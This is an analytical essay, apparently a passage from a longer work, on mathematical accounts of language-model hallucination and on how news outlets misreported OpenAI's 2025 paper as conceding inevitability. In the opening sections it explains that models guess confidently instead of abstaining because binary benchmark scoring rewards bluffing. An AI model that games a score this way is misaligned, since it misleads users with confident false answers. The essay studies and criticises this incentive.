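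Under this rule, a guess never scores lower than an abstention, and it scores higher on average if the answer has some chance of being right. A model that guesses at 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know will get about three right and make about 997 false statements. It will still score about three points more than a model that abstains every time and makes no false statements. The proof takes a few lines, and its authors call it trivial. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing.

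The same reasoning applies to a model with a search engine. Search can supply many missing facts, but when it finds nothing, binary grading still rewards a guess.

To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine use it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions, multiple choice | None |
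| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning, multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about a text's form | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real users' requests | Partial |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks with fixed answers | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing faults in software | None |
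| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | None |

The exception, WildBench, may also reward guessing. It uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" one with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

The survey shows that prominent benchmarks don't reward abstention, but ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some have little to do with hallucination. IFEval, for instance, includes tasks such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, for which "I don't know" would hardly be an appropriate response. Other tests do reward abstention. BBQ, a social bias test that appears on a separate safety leaderboard, includes questions where the right answer is that nobody can tell, such as which of two people seen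 running from an explosion planted the bomb.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *c* of being right then expects to score

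*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at 90%. Several exams for people have used similar penalties, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the penalty in the question matters because a model that doesn't know it can't tell whether a 60% chance of being right is high enough to justify answering.

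The argument is weakest where it moves from benchmarks to model behavior. The proof shows which policy earns the most points, and the survey shows how common the scoring rule is. Neither measures how much hallucination results from developers' pursuit of high scores, and OpenAI's post says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The best support comes from training experiments such as Song and colleagues', in which rewarding only correct answers made models much less willing to decline. But that reward was part of the training, whereas a leaderboard influences a model only through its developers' decisions. Developers can also accept a lower score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's small reasoning model, which guessed far less than o4-mini on SimpleQA but got slightly fewer answers right.

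## Autumn 2025: how the paper was reported as an admission

OpenAI published its post about hallucination on September 5, 2025, and the technology site TechCrunch covered it two days later. Ha (2025), in *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, summarized most of it accurately, including the example of unpredictable birthdays, the tests that reward guessing and the proposal to penalize confident errors. But he also wrote that OpenAI "acknowledges" that hallucinations "remain a fundamental challenge for all large language models", then added in his own words "one that will never be completely eliminated".

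OpenAI had not acknowledged this. The sentence Ha was quoting continues "but we are working hard to further reduce them", and at the end of the same post Kalai and colleagues list the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception. Ha's added words are outside the quotation marks, but they complete a sentence about what OpenAI acknowledges, so most readers would take them for the company's view.

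Other writers soon made inevitability their main point. The German technology site heise ran a short article, *OpenAI Paper*, with "apparently unavoidable" in its headline. On September 12, Parra Moyano (2025), a professor at the business school IMD, used the paper as the basis for a column on corporate strategy, *LLMs will hallucinate forever*. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, ran *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*, an essay by Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield. On September 18, the trade publication Computerworld ran the strongest headline, Swain's (2025) *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws*. The Decoder, an AI news site, also attributed the claim to the company in *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*.

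*Science* took the opposite view in a news article by Celina Zhao on October 28. A user of the discussion site Slashdot, sciencehabit, posted the article's opening paragraphs under the title *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*.

The table compares a sentence from each report with the closest one in the paper or the post.

| Report | Its claim | Closest sentence by Kalai and colleagues | What changed |
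|---|---|---|---|
| Ha, TechCrunch | The challenge "will never be completely eliminated" | "a fundamental challenge for all large language models, but we are working hard" (post) | A present difficulty became a permanent one |
| heise | The post "states that hallucinations cannot be avoided" | Rare facts "cannot be predicted from patterns alone and hence lead to hallucinations" (post) | An explanation of pretraining became a claim about chatbots |
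| Parra Moyano, IMD | Hallucination is "a Gödelian inevitability" | None | Gödel's theorem plays no part in the proof |
| Xing, The Conversation | Hallucinations "are mathematically inevitable" | "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models" (paper) | The condition disappeared |
| Swain, Computerworld | "AI systems will always make a certain percentage of mistakes" | "all base models will err on inherently unlearnable IIV facts" (paper) | Base models became AI systems, and the type of fact disappeared |
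| The Decoder | "OpenAI says language models will always hallucinate" | "But even with labels, some errors are inevitable" (post) | Errors from pretraining became errors in every language model |
| Zhao, *Science* | "that doesn't mean hallucinations are inevitable" | "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain" (post) | Nothing |

The heise article contradicts itself. It begins by claiming that even OpenAI thinks a chatbot without hallucinations is impossible, and ends by saying that a model can decline to answer instead of hallucinating. The ending paraphrases OpenAI's reply to the misconception but omits the reply's first words, "They are not". Just before this paraphrase, heise quotes OpenAI's separate reply about accuracy, that no model will ever answer every question correctly.

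The Decoder has a similar problem. It states twice that OpenAI expects models to hallucinate forever, then accurately describes how tests could stop rewarding guesses. It also gives the encouraging example of a Stanford mathematics professor who spent a year trying an unsolved problem on OpenAI's models. Earlier versions gave wrong answers, but the latest one responded that it couldn't solve the problem.

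### Explanations that are not in the paper

Xing evidently read the paper with some care, because his essay gives the correct penalty for a wrong answer where the paper has a misprint. But his account of the theorem is much less reliable.

He writes that hallucinations are not just a side effect of how developers currently train AI, but the paper derives them from that training. Kalai and colleagues call calibration, and hence errors, "a natural consequence of the standard cross-entropy objective", the loss that pretraining minimizes.

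Xing also says the error rate for generating text is about twice the error rate for judging it because a model predicts one word at a time and "mistakes can accumulate over multiple predictions". The proof contains no such argument, and Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't rely on next-word prediction. The factor of two comes from the coin toss in the Is-It-Valid problem, which makes only half of the tester's items valid answers.

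A model that makes a single prediction is enough to show this. Suppose it knows nothing about anyone's birthday and picks one of the 365 dates in one step, each with equal probability, so mistakes can't accumulate. The sorter built from this model rejects every date, so it misclassifies the valid half of the items. The model itself is wrong 364 times out of 365, or 99.7% of the time, which is just under double the sorter's 50% error rate.

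The two explanations suggest different remedies. If errors accumulated word by word, shorter answers or a different way of generating text should solve the problem. But according to the theorem, a model that wrote whole sentences at once would have the same difficulty with birthdays.

Çelebi (2025) gave the same explanation on September 17 in the Dataconomy article *OpenAI researchers identify the mathematical causes of AI hallucinations*. According to the subheading, "error accumulation and binary scoring systems" make confident fabrications unavoidable. The OpenAI paper does discuss binary scoring, but people can choose to score tests differently.

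Xing did preserve one important condition. He reports that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, *base models* should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. But he then introduces DeepSeek-V3's three wrong guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday with "Sure enough." The researchers had asked an assistant in the DeepSeek app, so the guesses don't test a prediction about base models, and three answers about one person couldn't confirm a rate anyway.

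His main argument doesn't depend on the mathematics. He says users would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance, and that checking its confidence would cost too much. He writes that it "wouldn't be difficult to reduce hallucinations" using the paper's insights, but concludes that they will persist until business incentives change. That conclusion is a forecast about companies, which would be odd if hallucinations were mathematically inevitable.

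Parra Moyano departs further from the paper. Like Banerjee and colleagues a year earlier, he appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He compares the training data to a company rulebook that can't cover every situation. When a question falls into a gap, he writes, the AI can't admit that it doesn't know, as a human can, so it invents an answer.

A stranger's birthday isn't unprovable in Gödel's sense, since a registry office can look it up. Parra Moyano also contradicts his own claim that AI can't admit ignorance. In the column's next few sentences, he grants that a system could say "I don't know" and remain consistent, then reports that abstention rose from about 1% in OpenAI's previous models to over 50% in GPT-5. Those figures describe two small models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, on the SimpleQA test, but they still show that a model can admit ignorance.

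### How Computerworld turned the theorem into an admission

Swain opens by reporting that OpenAI has "acknowledged in its own research" that language models will always hallucinate, because of mathematical constraints "that cannot be solved through better engineering". He is right that the theorem holds even for perfect training data, but most of the rest of his opening is wrong.

Swain's evidence is the theorem, which he quotes as "the generative error rate is at least twice the IIV misclassification rate". Kalai and colleagues give a short version in their introduction, but with a symbol that means "at least, approximately". The full inequality subtracts two terms, one for miscalibration, and without that term the statement is false. The birthday model that abstains for the 20% of people missing from its corpus is a counterexample. Its misclassification rate is 10%, so Swain's version implies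 that at least 20% of its answers are wrong, but it makes no errors.

Even the shortened inequality wouldn't show that AI will make "a certain percentage of mistakes, no matter how much the technology improves", because it contains no fixed percentage. The minimum depends on how well a model can tell valid answers from invalid ones, and better data or a better model can improve that ability.

One of Swain's own examples is clearly an engineering flaw that engineering can fix. He reports that several assistants miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but a better model, DeepSeek-R1, counts them reliably.

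Swain then lists "three mathematical factors that made hallucinations inevitable": rare facts, tasks beyond "current architectures" and problems too hard for any computer. Kalai and colleagues discuss rare facts and poor models under the heading "Error factors for base models" and computational hardness under "Additional factors". They present all three as causes of error but do not claim that they make hallucinations inevitable in every model. A model can still abstain when asked for a rare fact or to decrypt an unbreakable code, and better architectures might handle tasks that are beyond "current" ones.

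Swain also misattributes a quotation. He writes that OpenAI "stated in the paper" that ChatGPT also hallucinates, that GPT-5 does so less, and that hallucinations remain a fundamental challenge for all large language models. The passage comes from the second paragraph of the company's post and does not appear in the paper. Swain ends the quotation with a period just before the clause about reducing hallucinations further, where Ha had also stopped. He may have taken the words from the post itself or from someone else's quotation of it. He uses the passage to support his headline, although OpenAI explicitly rejects the headline's claim in the same post.

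Under the subheading "OpenAI's own models failed basic tests", Swain gives PersonQA hallucination rates for o1, o3 and o4-mini. These rates come from a third document, OpenAI's April 2025 system card, and have no role in the theorem. He describes the test as summarizing public information, although it consists of questions about people. He also uses the rates to contrast advanced reasoning models with "simpler systems", but o1 is a reasoning model too. The post included a newer comparison with the opposite result, in which gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini.

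Later in the article, Swain reports that the industry's evaluation methods "actively encouraged the problem", which is faithful to the paper. But Kalai and colleagues reject even a weaker reading of the headline, in which better tests would reduce hallucinations but some would always remain.

### What the copies dropped and added

Several websites took their account from Computerworld's article, and some cut the more accurate part. A blog that copied the article on September 22 kept only the headline, the line beneath it and the first two paragraphs, which didn't mention benchmarks. On the same day usonian (2025), a member of the forum Democratic Underground, posted the article with the comment that this was no "tiny bug that we'll fix tonight". FlowingData, a site about statistics and data visualization, introduced hallucinations as "computer errors" and reproduced the paragraph on the three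 factors, along with an analyst's remark that AI "lacks the humility to acknowledge uncertainty".

Other outlets made the wording stronger. Mind Matters credited Computerworld but wrote that OpenAI itself "said that there is no way" AI will ever stop hallucinating, and added that AI will always need human guidance. Evotek, a Vietnamese technology site, changed "admits" to "confirms" in its headline, *OpenAI Confirms AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Unavoidable*, and wrote that the company had "officially acknowledged" the problem. OpenAI's only official statement on the question was the post in which it called inevitability a misconception.

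The blogger paserbyp reproduced the article but added a link to the paper after the first quotation from the researchers, which made the article easier to check.

Xing's essay spread mostly through reprints, because The Conversation lets other outlets republish its articles under a Creative Commons license. Live Science, ScienceAlert, the South African site Stuff and an Australian trade publication all republished it. The Australian version dropped the word "tomorrow" from the end of the headline, which made the forecast slightly less dramatic. Live Science and ScienceAlert both kept the mistaken sentence about accumulating errors, although Live Science described its version as edited. ScienceAlert also added a photograph with a caption about researchers' concern over "deceptive behavior" in AI models. Deception is a separate subject, since a model can guess a birthday wrongly without trying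 to deceive anyone.

Futurism's rewrite, *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, changed Xing's essay more than the reprints did. It presented his argument as something an "Expert Finds", although he was giving his opinion of other people's research. Xing had written that cheaper computing might eventually make it affordable for AI to check its own confidence, but Futurism concluded that guessing "will always remain a far more economical and affordable option".

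Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, based its report on TechCrunch's but weakened Ha's "never be completely eliminated" to "unlikely to be fully resolved". OpenAI did not write that either, but it is a reasonable forecast.

Even the accurate article in *Science* lost its main point in one retelling. The blogger Simanaitis (2025), in *Fake It Till It Makes It*, kept the subheading's claim that teaching chatbots to say "I don't know" could curb hallucinations but could also break AI's business model. But in January 2026 KRWG (2026), a public radio station in New Mexico, carried a summary that claimed admitting ignorance "would be financially devastating" and ended "AI will always be flawed." Zhao had written only that admitting ignorance could be a serious problem for a company trying to grow, and had denied that hallucinations were inevitable.

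The Illinois Institute of Technology's library later presented the claim as settled knowledge. In a research guide, it tells students, "We now know that LLM hallucinations are inevitable", although it adds that they may become less frequent. It also recommends checking facts when using generative AI. This is good advice whether or not the claim is true, because nobody has built a general chatbot that never hallucinates.

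In May 2026 a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, resubmitted the Swain article. The new title omitted "not just engineering flaws" and added the original date. The accompanying copy of the article kept the old headline and still attributed the post's words to the paper. The submission received two points and no comments, while a thread about Kalai and colleagues' own post had reached 278 points and 45 comments. Old news rarely attracts votes, so the difference is weak evidence about which account more people believed.

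By September 2026, the claim could appear without the paper's name. *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate* (Voss, 2026) opens with "A 2025 mathematical proof", which supposedly showed that hallucinations can't be eliminated "under current LLM architectures". If Voss means OpenAI's paper, the description is wrong, because the theorem doesn't depend on a model's architecture and Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. Voss also cites practical figures, including hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools. Such rates measure particular products and can't establish that any error is unavoidable.

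### Coverage of the incentive argument

Many writers reported the paper without claiming inevitability. Two days after TechCrunch, Desmarais (2025) wrote for Euronews that OpenAI blamed hallucinations on rewards for guessing, and she didn't present them as a permanent limitation. Her account of the mechanism is muddled, because she says language models reward chatbots, whereas the rewards in the paper come from the tests.

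In their *Education Week* article *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words That Are Essential to Learning*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) compared chatbots to students who haven't done the reading but raise their hands anyway. They explained that "I don't know" earns the same score as a wrong answer. They called this a training score, although the paper's survey covers benchmarks, which developers use to compare finished models. Confusing the two hides the weakest step in the paper's argument, the inference from how people test models to how developers train them.

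InfoQ (2025), a site for software developers, used the word "inevitable" correctly. Its report began with the incentives, then explained that errors from pretraining would be inevitable even if every statement in the data were labeled true or false. The claim closely follows a sentence in the post, and InfoQ applied it only to pretraining.

*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, treated the paper as evidence against the idea that hallucination is inherent in language models. heise had earlier reported that hallucinations were apparently unavoidable, but its longer follow-up, *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea*, in effect took the same view as the newsletter. It described hallucination as "a technical problem that can be analyzed and thus fundamentally addressed", and reminded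 readers that a company's research paper may serve purposes beyond science.

The United Nations University's post *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* was also mostly accurate, describing hallucinations as predictable outcomes of how people train and evaluate AI. But it applied the 20% minimum hallucination rate for birthdays to "the AI" in general, when Kalai and colleagues had predicted it for base models.

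Some outlets presented even the incentive argument as a confession. KnowTechie opened *OpenAI wants chatbots to guess less, admit more* with "OpenAI has a confession to make", namely that the smartest chatbots still make things up. In *Lies Generator*, Futurism reported OpenAI as saying that it and its imitators had made "a grave structural error" in training AI, but the phrase is Futurism's own. The researchers do criticize common practice, including their own company's, but they direct the criticism at benchmarks.

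At the other extreme, Geeky Gadgets reported that OpenAI "claims to have cracked the code". The article, a summary of a video by the YouTube commentator Wes Roth, has "openai just solved hallucinations" in its web address. Kalai and colleagues proposed a new way to score tests but didn't claim to have built a general assistant that never hallucinates. The post describes hallucination as "stubbornly hard to fully solve".

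Few of these reports included an independent expert who disagreed with the writer's interpretation. One exception is Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, which put Xing's forecast about users to a researcher named Velldal. Velldal replied that people want clear answers, "but not if they're wrong".

### Why reporters read it as an admission

Kalai and colleagues made the misreading easier. In the abstract, they write that hallucinations "in pretrained language models will arise through natural statistical pressures". They mean models that have only been pretrained, but every chatbot was pretrained at some point, so an outsider could easily think the sentence covered ChatGPT. In the introduction, they add that the analysis applies to models that reason and search. They don't state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models until several pages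 later, after deriving the calibration term, and they leave it out of the abstract.

Santosh Vempala, who wrote the paper with Kalai and others, has not always stated the condition clearly either. The organizers' summary of his December 2025 talk on the paper correctly limited the result to pretrained models and described a scoring method meant to eliminate hallucinations. But he also told Georgia Tech that hallucinations are inevitable because language models are calibrated to limited data, and only a reader who knows the theorem would recognize "calibrated" as a condition.

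Unclear writing in the paper can't explain the reports that drew on the post, where the denial is in plain English. Their writers more likely confused accuracy with hallucination. OpenAI does predict that a model will never answer every question correctly. Anyone who assumes that a model must either answer correctly or hallucinate will read this as a prediction that hallucinations will never end. heise's first article quotes the sentence about accuracy this way. Ha may have made the same inference, since his extra clause also contains "never", but his article doesn't show where the clause came from.

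Headlines probably presented the paper as an admission because people tend to believe a company that speaks against its own interests. Swain wrote that the admission "carried particular weight" because OpenAI had created ChatGPT. Academics had been publishing proofs that hallucination is inevitable for almost two years, so the company's involvement was the newest part of the story. But OpenAI conceded less than the word "admits" implies. It had already been publishing its models' hallucination rates for months, and in the post it blamed tests that the whole field uses and promoted GPT-5 as an improvement.

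The wish for a striking headline may explain "admits", but it doesn't explain the underlying mistake. People trying to explain the mathematics had already made it. Xing's essay on what the paper demonstrated didn't present it as a confession, but still concluded that hallucinations were mathematically inevitable.

Reliance on secondary sources explains how the claim of an admission spread better than how it began. Mind Matters, Evotek and FlowingData all took their accounts from Computerworld and could have written them without opening the paper. The IIT librarians cited both the paper and Swain's article in support of their guide, which claims that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues dispute that claim in the paper's passage on calibration.

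## 2025 and 2026: proofs about AI agents and other limits, and their coverage

Kalai and colleagues treat computational hardness as one of several causes of error, and a model can avoid such errors by abstaining. Two months before their paper appeared, a father and son, Sikka and Sikka (2025), based an impossibility claim on computation alone in *Hallucination Stations*. The paper argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can't correctly carry out a task that needs more, or check whether another system has done so. It applies this argument to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes with little supervision.

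### A limit on computation

The limit comes from the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots. A transformer compares every token in a text with every other token, so a text of *N* tokens requires about *N*² comparisons. Each comparison takes about *d* operations, where *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. The total work is therefore roughly proportional to *N*² × *d*, written as O(*N*²·*d*).

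The content of a prompt does not affect how many operations the model performs. Sikka and Sikka ran a small Llama model on prompts of 17 tokens, and it performed 109,243,372,873 operations every time, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or asked for the solution to an equation.

Some tasks need more steps than this. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task "of complexity O(*n*³) or higher", with *n* smaller than *N*, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident, and they don't consider a model that declines the task.

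The idea behind the theorem is sound, since no machine can finish a task in fewer steps than it requires, but the theorem is wrong as stated. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (grids of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. For 2 × 2 matrices that is only eight, well within any model's limit. O(*n*³) describes how the work grows as *n* increases, so it is little help in judging a single prompt.

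The theorem doesn't rule out a correct product for large matrices if the prompt contains them in full. Two *n* × *n* matrices contain 2*n*² numbers, so *N* is at least 2*n*², and *N*² is at least 4*n*⁴. With *n* = 100, the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, while *N*² is at least 400 million. A model may still get the product wrong, but this bound doesn't explain why.

Sikka and Sikka also use the task of listing every string of *k* tokens, which Xu and colleagues had tried on real models. They add that a model can't state how many such strings there are. But counting the strings is much easier than listing them. With two possible tokens and *k* = 20, the list has 1,048,576 entries, a number that takes only five multiplications to calculate.

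Sikka and Sikka's example about checking is the traveling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. For 20 cities there are roughly 10^17 possible routes, too many for a checker to compare, and they conclude that one agent can't in general verify another's work. But they get the 10^17 figure by allowing the checker no shortcuts. The Held–Karp method, from 1962, finds the shortest route through 20 cities in about 400 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. If the customer only wants a route under 1,000 kilometers, checking one takes 20 additions.

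They do describe one task designed to exceed the limit, a prompt that requires a model to perform more operations than it performs when answering that prompt. As in the diagonal argument, the model fails because the task is constructed from the model's own behavior.

### Longer answers, tools and outside checkers

A model runs its computation again for every token it writes, so a longer answer takes more operations. The Llama model in the experiment used about 6.4 billion operations per token. If it wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, it would perform at least 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times as many as for the prompt alone. Pencil and paper help people in the same way, by letting them multiply numbers too long to multiply in their heads.

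Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, though they call this an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later. They argue that each reasoning step is still subject to the same bound, but this matters little if the model can divide a task into small steps, as every computer program does. They also argue that the number of reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. This objection is fair for tasks whose length grows exponentially, but those soon become impractical for ordinary computers too.

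As evidence, they cite a study by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, which takes 1,023 moves with ten disks and over a million with 20. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, praise the study's rigor but argue that artifacts of the experiment confound its conclusion. They call the failure an "agentic gap" instead of a limit on reasoning. A program of a few lines can print the moves for any number of disks, so a model that can write and run code only has to write the program, and another machine carries out the million steps.

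In January 2025 Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers had proved hard limits on what transformers can do with certain problems, and that ways around them "increasingly look like short-term fixes". A year later, the software engineer Neel Somani gave ChatGPT a mathematics problem and got a full solution after 15 minutes. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, he used a tool called Harmonic to put the proof into a form that a computer could check, and it was correct. By April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) had described cases in which algorithms proposed a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human help. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that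 he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

None of this contradicts the limits on a single pass through a transformer. A proof checker goes through a finished proof line by line, so the work depends on the proof's length, not on how hard the proof was to find. The checker also isn't a language model, so Sikka and Sikka's claim about agents checking agents doesn't apply to it. But such checkers exist only for work with precise rules, such as proofs and calculations. No program can verify a biography this way, and even for a proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

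Sikka and Sikka accept much of this. They write that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention systems that combine models with more rigorous methods. One of their references for these methods is the website of Vianai Systems, Vishal Sikka's company, so he has a commercial interest in the remedy.

### From a complexity bound to "functional work"

The paper attracted little attention until Wired featured it in January 2026. Futurism followed with a stronger headline, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. In that article, Landymore quotes the condition that the limit applies to tasks "beyond a certain complexity", but adds that this level is "pretty low". For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a *d* of 3,000, *N*² × *d* is three billion operations. Neither Landymore nor the Sikkas show that booking a hotel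 takes more operations than that.

Futurism placed Vishal Sikka's remark to Wired, "There is no way they can be reliable," under its headline. Near the end of the article, he also says that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The two statements are compatible if the first is about language models on their own. Agents already have other components, so a reader who stops at the top of the page will wrongly apply the remark to agents.

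Landymore reports OpenAI's position better than most coverage from the previous autumn. He includes both its prediction that accuracy will never reach 100% and its denial that hallucinations are inevitable, but he attributes them to the paper when they come from the company's post. He also claims that hardly any popular chatbot abstains when uncertain, although GPT-5's small reasoning model often abstained on SimpleQA.

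Gizmodo's headline was "AI Agents Are Poised to Hit A Mathematical Wall, Study Finds". "Poised" suggests that progress will soon stop, but the bound comes from the transformer's 2017 design, so any limit it sets on agents has applied from the start. The blogger Arnold (2026), in *AI and Hitting a Math Wall*, likewise wrote that the technology was about to hit "a computational brick wall". A post on a European Commission discussion site, *Human Checkpoints for Review and Judgment in the Age of AGI*, cites Gizmodo's article and argues that the limits of agents make human review a design requirement. Human review is often sensible, but the theorem is a poor argument for it, since a person can't compare 10^17 routes either.

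### Accuracy against breadth

Other theorems concern what a generator can learn from correct examples alone, with no limit on computing time. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan imagine a numbered list of possible languages, each an infinite set of strings. One is the true language, but the generator isn't told which. An adversary shows it strings from the true language one at a time, in any order, and must eventually show them all. After each example, the generator has to produce a new string. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings belong to the true language.

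Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can succeed for every such list, provided it can check whether any given string belongs to any given language on the list. This is a positive result about hallucination, but the generator's output may lack variety, because it can succeed by keeping to a small, safe part of the language.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas studied whether a generator can achieve breadth, meaning that it can produce every valid string, without also producing invalid ones. They proved that for most lists of languages, a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token, can't do this.

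An endless street illustrates the conflict. Its houses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with at most one number missing. The generator sees genuine addresses, and nobody tells it when an address doesn't exist. If it always outputs the number after the highest one it has seen, it will stop making mistakes once it has seen an address beyond the missing number, if there is one. But it will never output a lower number that it hasn't seen yet.

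Now suppose the generator is meant to cover the whole street, and the examples so far have skipped number 13. If the street has no number 13, the generator must eventually stop producing it. Once it does, the adversary can show number 13 and withhold number 50 until the generator drops that too, then repeat the process with other numbers. Every house appears in the end, so the generator has repeatedly excluded houses that exist.

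The loss of breadth can be tiny. On this street, the generator could exclude only the lowest number it hasn't seen. If the street has no number 13, then 13 eventually becomes the lowest unseen number and stays so, and the generator covers every real house. If no number is missing, the generator leaves out one house at a time. The theorem rules out complete coverage with complete accuracy, but it doesn't imply that an accurate generator must have a narrow range of output. With other lists of languages, the loss may be much greater.

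The most important assumption is that the generator is never shown an error labeled as one. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that accuracy and breadth are compatible for every list if the generator also receives examples of invalid strings. In the street example, the generator can offer every number until someone tells it that 13 doesn't exist. People provide similar information during post-training when they mark answers as wrong, though their feedback covers only a small share of possible errors.

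A later refinement, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), lets the generator make mistakes forever but limits how often. For some collections of languages, generation is impossible at one permitted rate but possible at a higher one. For others, no rate is high enough, because an adversary can prevent any algorithm from ever producing a correct string. These collections must be too large to put in a numbered list, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every collection that can be listed.

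Chatbot users rarely need full breadth. Someone who asks for a restaurant in Lyon doesn't care whether the model could produce every true sentence about Lyon. The generators in these theorems can also write about anything, whereas a chatbot has to respond to a question. For a chatbot, giving up breadth would mostly mean abstaining on some questions, and how much that mattered would depend on which ones.

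### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a limit in how a model combines what it has already learned. Karpowicz, a researcher at Samsung's AI center in Warsaw, compares answering a question to an auction in which parts of the network, each with partial knowledge, compete to influence the result. When the parts compete over the same fact, he proves, no method of combining them can have all four of these properties:

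- **Truthful reporting.** The parts report their knowledge accurately.
- **Conservation of information.** The answer carries no more confidence than the parts supplied.
- **Participation.** Every relevant part contributes.
- **Optimality.** The answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

He first proves this for an idealized auction, using a theorem from economics about groups whose members have private information. A second version, for parts that make probability forecasts, relies on Jensen's inequality. Suppose two parts give the next word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and each receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of its probability. The penalties are 0.105 and 0.511, which average 0.308. If the model averages the two forecasts to get 0.75, its penalty is 0.288, which is 0.020 lower. Karpowicz interprets this kind of surplus as confidence the parts didn't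 supply. It disappears if both parts give the same probability.

Nothing in this example is false. The next word may be right, and 0.75 is a reasonable compromise between the forecasts. Karpowicz says his theorem doesn't prove that an answer must be incorrect. In a third version, about the transformer itself, the surplus is always positive, but its size depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts. A different division changes the surplus but not the model's output, so the surplus, which Karpowicz calls "bookkeeping, not a verdict", can't measure whether the output is true.

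Of the four properties, users need truthfulness. They also want a model to use what it has learned, but they have no reason to care whether every relevant part of the network contributes. Strict conservation would be harmful. Karpowicz proves that reasoning must violate it to bring out substantial new content, and concludes that conservation is "the wrong lever for safety". A system can therefore give up conservation and still answer truthfully.

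Karpowicz's own example supports this. Someone asks how trade talks between two countries ended, and the model has information about the talks but not the result. It could invent an agreement with a 15% cut in tariffs, or reply that the countries were negotiating but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz describes the second answer as truthful and says it uses the available knowledge. Its drawback is that people may find it irritating and prefer a complete story. That is a problem of taste and training incentives, and it doesn't show that a model must invent the tariff cut.

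The paper's title is hard to reconcile with its contents. In a revised version that cites work from 2026, Karpowicz calls the limit "a conditional one" and writes that it doesn't prove every model or every query must fail. He also uses two definitions of hallucination. In a note on terminology he gives the usual one, which includes factual errors and unsupported statements, but his theorem is about excess confidence, which can accompany a true answer. He leaves tests on real models to future work.

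In the more practical part of the paper, Karpowicz argues that a model's internal signals can't certify truth in the worst case, but that under certain conditions a program can check whether an answer follows from outside evidence that people have approved. A supported answer can still be false if the evidence is wrong. He also cites a 2025 result by Karbasi and colleagues, similar to the one about breadth, that automatic detection of hallucinations is impossible for a detector that learns only from correct examples but becomes possible when experts supply labeled errors.

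Loose descriptions make such theorems hard to trace through the press. Voss cites an unnamed 2025 proof that could be Sikka and Sikka's, Karpowicz's, or Kalai and colleagues'. None of the three shows that guardrails can never bring the hallucination rate to zero.

### The July 2026 report about tasks beyond AI

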